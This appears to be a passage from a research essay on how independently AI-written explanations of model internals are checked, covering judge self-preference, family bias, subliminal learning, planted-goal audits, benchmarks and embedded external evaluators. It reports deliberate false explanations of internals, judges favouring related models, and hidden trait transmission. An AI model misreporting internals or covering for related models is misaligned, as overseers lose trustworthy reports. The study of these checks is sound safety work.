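Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They give both checkers a statement and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both checkers accept both statements, they must share an error. An auditor could do the same with "the model suspects a test" and "the model does not suspect a test". The method misses any error that both checkers make consistently. For written answers, after a correction for the models' tendency to say yes, it caught 30 to 78% of shared errors, depending on the dataset. For probes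 trained on both statements of each pair, it caught 5 to 77%.

### Preference for their own answers

Models often rate their own answers more highly than other judges do. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 questions from doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers to every question. For each answer, they calculated

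$$D = \text{average rank from the other seven judges} - \text{rank from its own author}$$

If a model ranks its own answer third and the others rank it fifth on average, $D$ is 2. All eight models favoured their own answers, with an average $D$ of 1.22 places. They did so without seeing who had written each answer, and adding the names reduced self-preference by about 0.09 places, so hiding authorship does not remedy this.

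This comparison keeps the answer fixed, so a model gets no credit for writing a better one. But it does not separate favouritism from a model's own mistakes. A model that has learned a wrong drug dose will write the wrong dose and later approve it, even if it does not favour its own work.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tried to separate a judge's favouritism towards its own answers from its confusion about hard questions. They took cases in which the judge had written the worse of two answers and measured how likely it was to prefer that answer. They then replaced that answer with an equally unsuccessful one from another model. The replacement should remove the favouritism but not the confusion.

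| Judge and task | Chance of preferring its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | 20.0 points |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general knowledge | 65.4% | 23.3 points |
| Llama-3.2-3B, mathematics | 30.6% | −5.1 points |
| GPT-4, news summaries | 49.2% | −17.8 points |

Over 37,448 comparisons, only 10.4% of the apparent self-preference exceeded this baseline. Most of the self-preference therefore came from poor judgement on hard questions, although some larger models still showed clear favouritism. These models are older than those Ansari and colleagues tested, so the share could differ for current models.

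*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) reached a compatible conclusion using tasks with verifiable answers. Stronger models preferred their own answers more, but often because those answers were better. Models favoured their own answers when those were worse mainly on tasks they were bad at. This is a concern for interpretability because models are still much less reliable at explaining internals than at answering ordinary questions.

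### Preference for relatives

A Claude model that grades another Claude model's report is judging a related model's work rather than its own. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of judging with 9,312 judgements by models from four open-weight families. No model judged its own answers.

Their results show why controlling for quality is essential. The Qwen judge preferred Qwen's answers to those of other families by 16 percentage points, which looks like strong bias, while the Yi judge showed no preference for Yi's. But Qwen's answers were generally better and Yi's generally worse. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared how different judges treated the same family's answers:

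| Family that wrote the answers | Support from its own family's judge | Average support from other judges |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% |

All four judges favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points. Controlling for human ratings of quality did not reduce the effect. Much of it may come from familiar wording, since text from their own family was easier for the judges to predict, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%. An explanation in a related model's style could therefore get a higher grade without being more accurate.

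Judges also favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. Goel and colleagues found that all nine of their judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%). Shared mistakes can explain at least part of this, because a judge will accept a wrong answer that it would also give.

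*CAREBench* (2026) is closer to an audit because its judges classify responses as acceptable or unacceptable for child safety. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 were somewhat less likely to label a response unacceptable if it came from their own model family. The analysis controlled for how strict each judge was and how often each model gave unacceptable responses.

Favouritism does not distort every comparison. In Anthropic's audit of the Haiku model with a planted goal, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote all the reports and Claude Opus 4.6 graded them. If Opus was equally lenient towards every report, the success rates would be too high, but the benefit of adding the NLA could still be real. The comparison would be unfair only if Opus graded reports more leniently when they quoted a Claude verbalizer.

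None of these studies tested whether an explainer describes a related model's internals too favourably, for example by calling a forbidden workaround an honest misunderstanding. To test this, researchers could adapt the design that Awuni and colleagues used. They could plant the same misbehaviour in models from several families, have investigators from each family audit all of them, and check whether investigators miss more in models from their own family.

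### Hidden signals and deliberate misreporting

Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, found that a model can pass on a trait through text that appears unrelated to it. They gave one model a preference, such as liking owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering the sequences, they trained a second model on them, and it acquired the same preference. The effect usually disappeared when the two models had different base models, even if they came from the same developer.

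Cloud and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. If both models start from the same weights, a small enough training step towards the first model's outputs also makes the second model more like the first, whatever the outputs are about. A person who reads the training text may find nothing wrong because the signal is not in the text's meaning.

Subliminal learning changes a model through training, so a judge that only reads an explanation does not acquire traits this way. But an explainer trained on labels written by a model with the same base could pick up the labeller's biases, even if every label is accurate. An NLA's verbalizer and reconstructor also start from the same model, and the reconstructor trains on the verbalizer's text, but Cloud and colleagues did not test this setup.

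Misleading text can work even without a shared base. In the warm-start experiment with false summaries, a reconstructor could have learned what the false statements stood for from their consistent pattern alone. Replacing the reconstructor with one from another family helps detect private conventions of this kind. Using labels from an unrelated model should reduce the risk of subliminal learning.

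Researchers have shown in a constructed setting that a language model can deliberately give false explanations of another model's internals. This does not show that explainers do so in ordinary use. High accuracy on harmless features is weak evidence that they don't, because an explainer has no reason to misreport such features. Mayne and colleagues note the same limit in their own results, which come from tasks where models had no clear incentive to mislead. They leave open whether explanations would be as faithful if models had such an incentive.

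### Accuracy against independence

The case for relatives rests on some direct evidence about internals, while the case for outsiders borrows more from other tasks:

| Finding | Task behind it | Does it concern explanations of internals? |
|---|---|---|
| Relatives explain activations more accurately | Describing features and activations | Yes |
| A model's own explanations predict its behaviour slightly better | Explaining answers about patients, incomes and dilemmas | No, only behaviour |
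| Errors overlap within and across families | Answering questions and grading answers | No |
| Probe errors overlap as much as text errors | Judging facts from activations | Partly |
| Judges favour themselves and their relatives | Grading written answers | No |
| Models with a shared base can pass on hidden traits | Training on unrelated text | No |

Two earlier results test relatedness within interpretability. Denamganaï swapped reconstructors between NLAs and found no measurable advantage for Qwen's own reconstructor and mixed results for Gemma's. In Oikarinen and Weng's tests, the SigLIP explanations still scored highest with an unrelated simulator. Neither result suggests that shared conventions explain most of a related explainer's success, but both studies were small and the second used image networks.

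The formula for different error rates shows how much accuracy an auditor can afford to give up for independence. If the checkers miss shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of false explanations, both miss

$$p_1 p_2 + r\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If an explainer and a related checker are each wrong 20% of the time, the within-family correlation of 0.36 from the probe study means that both fail together 9.8% of the time. An equally accurate checker from another family, with a correlation of 0.26, lowers this to 8.2%. But if the checker from the other family is wrong more than about 26% of the time, it is no better than the related one.

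A model from another family could easily lose accuracy when it has to take in a different model's activations. Llama explained its own activations far better than Qwen explained them, although poor conversion of the vectors probably caused much of the gap. For now, this favours using a related model to translate activations into text. Once the explanation is in ordinary English, an unrelated model can act as simulator, judge or investigator without needing any conversion. It is also less likely to share private conventions with the explainer or to prefer its style.

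Choosing another leading developer's model may not add much independence, however. Figures from Hossain and colleagues suggest that a weaker model would catch more of a leading model's errors. Two leading models that are each wrong 8% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.56, would both be wrong on about 4.8% of cases. If a small open model that is wrong 34% of the time replaced one of them, both would be wrong on about 3.6% of cases, because its errors have a correlation of only about 0.07 with those of leading models.

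Checking the strong model against the weak one would produce many false alarms. On yes-or-no questions, the two leading models would disagree in about 6% of cases, while the strong and weak models would disagree in about 35%. Someone would have to settle each disagreement, and a third language model might share the strong model's errors. Experiments on the subject model can settle some disagreements without relying on another model.

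## How far the checks in these cases were independent of the explainer

If an explainer and its related models all misinterpret an activation in the same way, they would write the same wrong explanation, make the same predictions from it and judge it correct. Whether anyone would notice the error depends on how the explanation is checked. The table shows the main check in each case, from GPT-4's descriptions of neurons to the audits of Claude.

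| Case | Explainer's relation to subject | Scored by | Main check | Would it expose an error shared by all the explainer's relatives? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's neurons | Same developer | GPT-4 | Predicted activations against real ones | Only if the error leads to wrong predictions |
| Llama's neurons (Transluce) | Fine-tuned copy | A simulator | Predicted activations against real ones | Only if the error leads to wrong predictions |
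| Llama's and Gemma's features (EleutherAI) | Same family or another developer | Llama-3.1-70B | Whether the feature is active, predicted against real | Only if the error leads to wrong predictions |
| Qwen's neurons (Goodfire) | Unclear | A judge model | Effect of simulated activations on Qwen's output | Only if the error leads to wrong predictions |
| Published circuits (Haklay and colleagues) | Another developer | GPT-5 | Swapping attention heads | Yes for the groups, no for their labels |
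| Circuits compiled from programs | None | GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | The original program | Yes, unless both judges misread the description |
| Llama and Qwen explaining themselves | Fine-tuned copy | Experiments on the subject | Predicted effect of changing an activation or removing a hint | Yes, for those predictions |
| Activation oracles | Fine-tuned copy | The researchers | Secrets trained into the subject | Yes |
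| Opus 4.6 replying in Russian | Fine-tuned copy | Anthropic's researchers | Faulty training data | Yes |
| Opus 4.6 planning a rhyme | Fine-tuned copy | Anthropic's researchers | Steering with an edited explanation | Yes for the rhyme, no for the rest of the explanation |
| Opus 4.6 suspecting a test | Fine-tuned copy | An automated grader | Steering and reworded prompts | Not in any single transcript |
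| Haiku 3.5 with a planted goal | Fine-tuned copy | Opus 4.6 | The planted goal | Yes, unless Opus misread the report |

A check could be strong even when the explainer was closely related to its subject. Activation oracles are copies of their subjects, but the researchers could compare their answers with a secret word. GPT-4 was much less closely related to GPT-2, but the check on its explanations relied on GPT-4's own interpretation of them. The claim in the table with the weakest check, that Opus 4.6 suspected a test in a particular conversation, is also the kind auditors most want to make.

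Feldhus and Kopf list 14 studies in which a language model wrote descriptions of a model's internals. In at least six of them, the explainer came from the same developer as the model it described. The explainer's identity can also be uncertain. Feldhus and Kopf give GPT-4o-mini as the source of Transluce's neuron descriptions, but Transluce reported using a fine-tuned copy of Llama.

### One shared error and six kinds of check

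In the earlier example, a unit responds only to capital cities, but the explainer labels it "city names" because every model in its family, including the explainer itself, uses "city" to mean "capital". The checks below are ordered from least to most independent.

A judge from the explainer's model family would approve the explanation. It could still catch an occasional careless error, because even very similar models do not make all the same mistakes. For example, it would probably reject "legal clauses" as a description of passages about Paris and Tokyo. But it offers little protection against a misunderstanding it shares with the explainer, and it may also rate explanations higher because their style is familiar.

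A judge from another family would not share the private meaning of "city". But if it receives only the passages the explainer saw, and they mention only capitals, it will probably approve the explanation too, since every capital is a city. Both models would then make the same error because they had the same evidence. They may also have encountered the same research, as Claude and GPT-5 had with the GPT-2 circuit. Giving an outside judge different passages may therefore help as much as choosing a different developer.

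Predicting activations on new text can refute an explanation regardless of how any model rates it. If "city names" implies that the unit responds to "Chicago" and the measured activation is zero, the explanation is wrong. But if the model making the prediction shares with the explainer a private meaning of "city names" that excludes Chicago, it will also predict zero, and the test will miss the error.

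The choice of test text matters just as much. Huang and colleagues tested GPT-4's explanations on examples from GPT-3.5, another OpenAI model. If GPT-3.5 had listed Paris, Tokyo and London for "city names", the examples would all have fitted the explanation without exposing its error. Names drawn at random from an atlas would have exposed it almost immediately.

An intervention tests what the unit does. If the unit represents cities in general, suppressing it should make the model worse at questions about Chicago as well as Paris. If only the answers about Paris get worse, "cities" is too broad an explanation. Feldhus and Kopf consider tests of this kind the most rigorous, but their survey lists only three studies that evaluated descriptions with interventions or steering, compared with ten that used a simulator's correlation.

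Interventions can give misleading results whether the explanation is right or wrong. Even if it is right, suppressing a unit may change nothing because another part of the model does the same job. Steering a model towards mice may produce output about mice even if the explanation was wrong. If a language model decides whether the new output matches the explanation, the result also depends partly on that model's judgement.

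Checking an explanation against a known answer avoids most of these problems. If researchers built the unit to respond only to capital cities, the explanation "city names" is wrong however many models approve it. Someone still has to compare the explanation with the answer, and a judge model related to the explainer might treat "cities" and "capitals" as equivalent. The comparison is safest when it needs no interpretation, as when the answer is a single secret word. The main drawback is that known answers exist only for models built or altered for the purpose.

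Evidence outside the model, such as its training data, provides the most independent check because people can inspect it without using any model. Most claims about activations cannot be checked this way. For example, no file records whether a model suspected it was being tested, and there may be none that explains why a unit responds to capitals. The case of the Russian replies was unusual because the explanation suggested a specific fault in the data that researchers could look for.

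Finding the fault supports the explanation only to the extent that the researchers would not have found it anyway. If $H$ is the hypothesis that faulty translations caused the replies and $E$ is the discovery of such translations, then

$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(E \mid H)\,P(H)}{P(E \mid H)\,P(H) + P(E \mid \neg H)\,P(\neg H)}$$

where $\neg H$ means that the hypothesis is false. Suppose that $H$ starts at 50% and that researchers would find faulty translations 90% of the time if it were true. If they would find them only 5% of the time otherwise, the discovery raises $H$ to about 95%. But large training sets contain many kinds of mistakes. If researchers would find such translations 60% of the time anyway, $H$ rises only to 60%. Searching for the same fault in languages that did not cause problems would help to show which case applies.

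This order is approximate, because using a model related to the explainer at any step can weaken a check. If a related model judges the outcome of an intervention, that check may be less independent than a prediction test in which a person reads the explanation. An auditor therefore needs to know which person or model chose the test, interpreted the explanation and decided the result.

### Benchmarks with known answers

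*FIND* (2023) is a benchmark of small functions, each a separate Python script, for an explainer to describe. The explainer sends a function inputs, receives the outputs, and writes either a description in words or a program that imitates the function. Some functions work on numbers and others on strings of text. Another group involves word meanings and factual associations, and for these a language model produces the outputs.

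Descriptions in words are automatically compared with the true explanation, while programs can be scored by how accurately they reproduce the function's behaviour. Scoring a program doesn't require a judge to decide what the explainer meant, so it avoids the problem with "city" and "capital". Huang and colleagues had this advantage in mind when they suggested explaining neurons in a programming language.

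*FIND* also lets researchers combine or corrupt functions. Suppose a function returns $3x + 2$ for whole numbers from 0 to 99, except for inputs from 10 to 15, where it returns random values. An explainer that tries 0, 1, 2 and 50 would probably conclude that the rule is $3x + 2$. Its program would be right on 94 of the 100 inputs but would miss the function's only unusual feature. A hidden trigger for bad behaviour poses the same difficulty on a much larger scale, since an explanation can score well on average and still be wrong about rare inputs.

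The known answers are less certain for functions that a language model carries out, because the model may not do exactly what it is supposed to do. If the explainer is related to this model, both might also interpret a word in the same unusual way. The numeric functions do not have this weakness.

*FIND* is mainly a test of experimental skill. Its functions have inputs and outputs but no activations for the explainer to read, and the explainer's task is to find a rule that is known to exist. Doing well shows that a model has an ability research agents need, but not that it can explain a feature of a large model, which may follow no simple rule.

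Networks with built-in circuits, such as the 84 small transformers that Khan and colleagues used, are closer to the real task because an agent can change their weights and activations. But they are much smaller and tidier than a language model.

Claude and Gemini described the built-in components of these circuits about equally well. On a larger model, Llama-3-8B, Claude did far better at describing the circuit used for addition, although that circuit had only ten components.

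Larger circuits also require finding the components that matter, which these tests leave out. Haklay and colleagues gave their agent a list of those components, since other methods exist for finding them. An auditor looking for an unknown goal has no such list and may explain hundreds of components correctly without examining the important ones.

Feldhus and Kopf propose a standard benchmark of real model components with agreed "gold" descriptions. This would make methods easier to compare, but an expert's label is less certain than an answer deliberately built into a model, as the doubtful "previous-token head" label in Pythia showed.

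Published answers also become less useful for checking explanations as models learn them. Feldhus and Kopf report that the indirect-object circuit is now a standard task in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. It is also the circuit that Claude could recite. Haklay and colleagues ran Claude without web access, but an agent with a search tool could look the answer up. Researchers can avoid this by generating new functions or compiling new programs for each test.

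Models with planted goals are more realistic because the subject is a full language model. But the results may not apply to natural behaviour, since a planted goal can be easier or harder to find than one that arose naturally. For production models, auditors still have to rely on interventions, predictions and any evidence they can find outside the model.

### What outside evaluators can check

Outsiders can run only the checks that a developer gives them access for. Nobody outside Anthropic could have searched Claude's training data for faulty translations, and intervening on a closed model requires access to its activations.

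In October 2026, Anthropic began giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to examine that information and share their evidence and conclusions. One of Anthropic's conditions for independence is that evaluators hold no equity in the company. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can require certain sensitive findings to be redacted.

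METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, examines how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

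OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four outside assessors. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, described its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), and Transluce described its own in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes OpenAI's plans for METR and Goodfire.

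| Assessor | What it will examine | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert alignment or control measures, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months, with limited access |
| Goodfire | Model internals, to help monitor and debug training | Uses its own platform; findings mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Can sample checkpoints and read training and monitoring records |
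| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations | Six weeks from early December; can use some of its own tools |

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-like access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed free to talk to employees. Transluce also says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

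OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but it cannot ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. Transluce will have access to at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. Transluce's complete report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Both organisations can explain publicly how these limits affected their conclusions.

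The strongest checks rely on training data and experiments on unreleased models, which developers are likely to keep confidential, so redaction affects these checks most. An evaluator who has seen the evidence can still rule out an error shared by a family of models, but readers of the published report have to trust the evaluator. That is usually better than trusting the explainer, provided the evaluator is free to report unwelcome results.

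Goodfire's position shows why financial ties matter too. It is the only one of the four that OpenAI has announced specifically to study model internals, and its main audience is OpenAI's own staff. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes Goodfire as backed by Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor. Both connections are reasons for Goodfire to publish tests that others can repeat, though neither shows that its findings will be biased.

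It is not public whether any of these evaluators use the developer's own models to explain activations. METR says on its website that AI companies have given it tokens (free use of their models) for evaluations, research and engineering. It used Anthropic's tokens mostly for data analysis during the November assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Claude therefore probably helped METR process evidence about Anthropic, but this is a different task from explaining Claude's activations.

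Goodfire's platform could run on a language model from any developer, so Goodfire's use of it does not settle the question either. An outsider who wanted to start from a copy of a GPT model for accuracy could get one only from OpenAI. The assessment could still be independent if the outsider chose the test text and ran the interventions, but readers would also need to know which model wrote the explanations. Transluce plans to document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, and could include the name of any explainer it uses.
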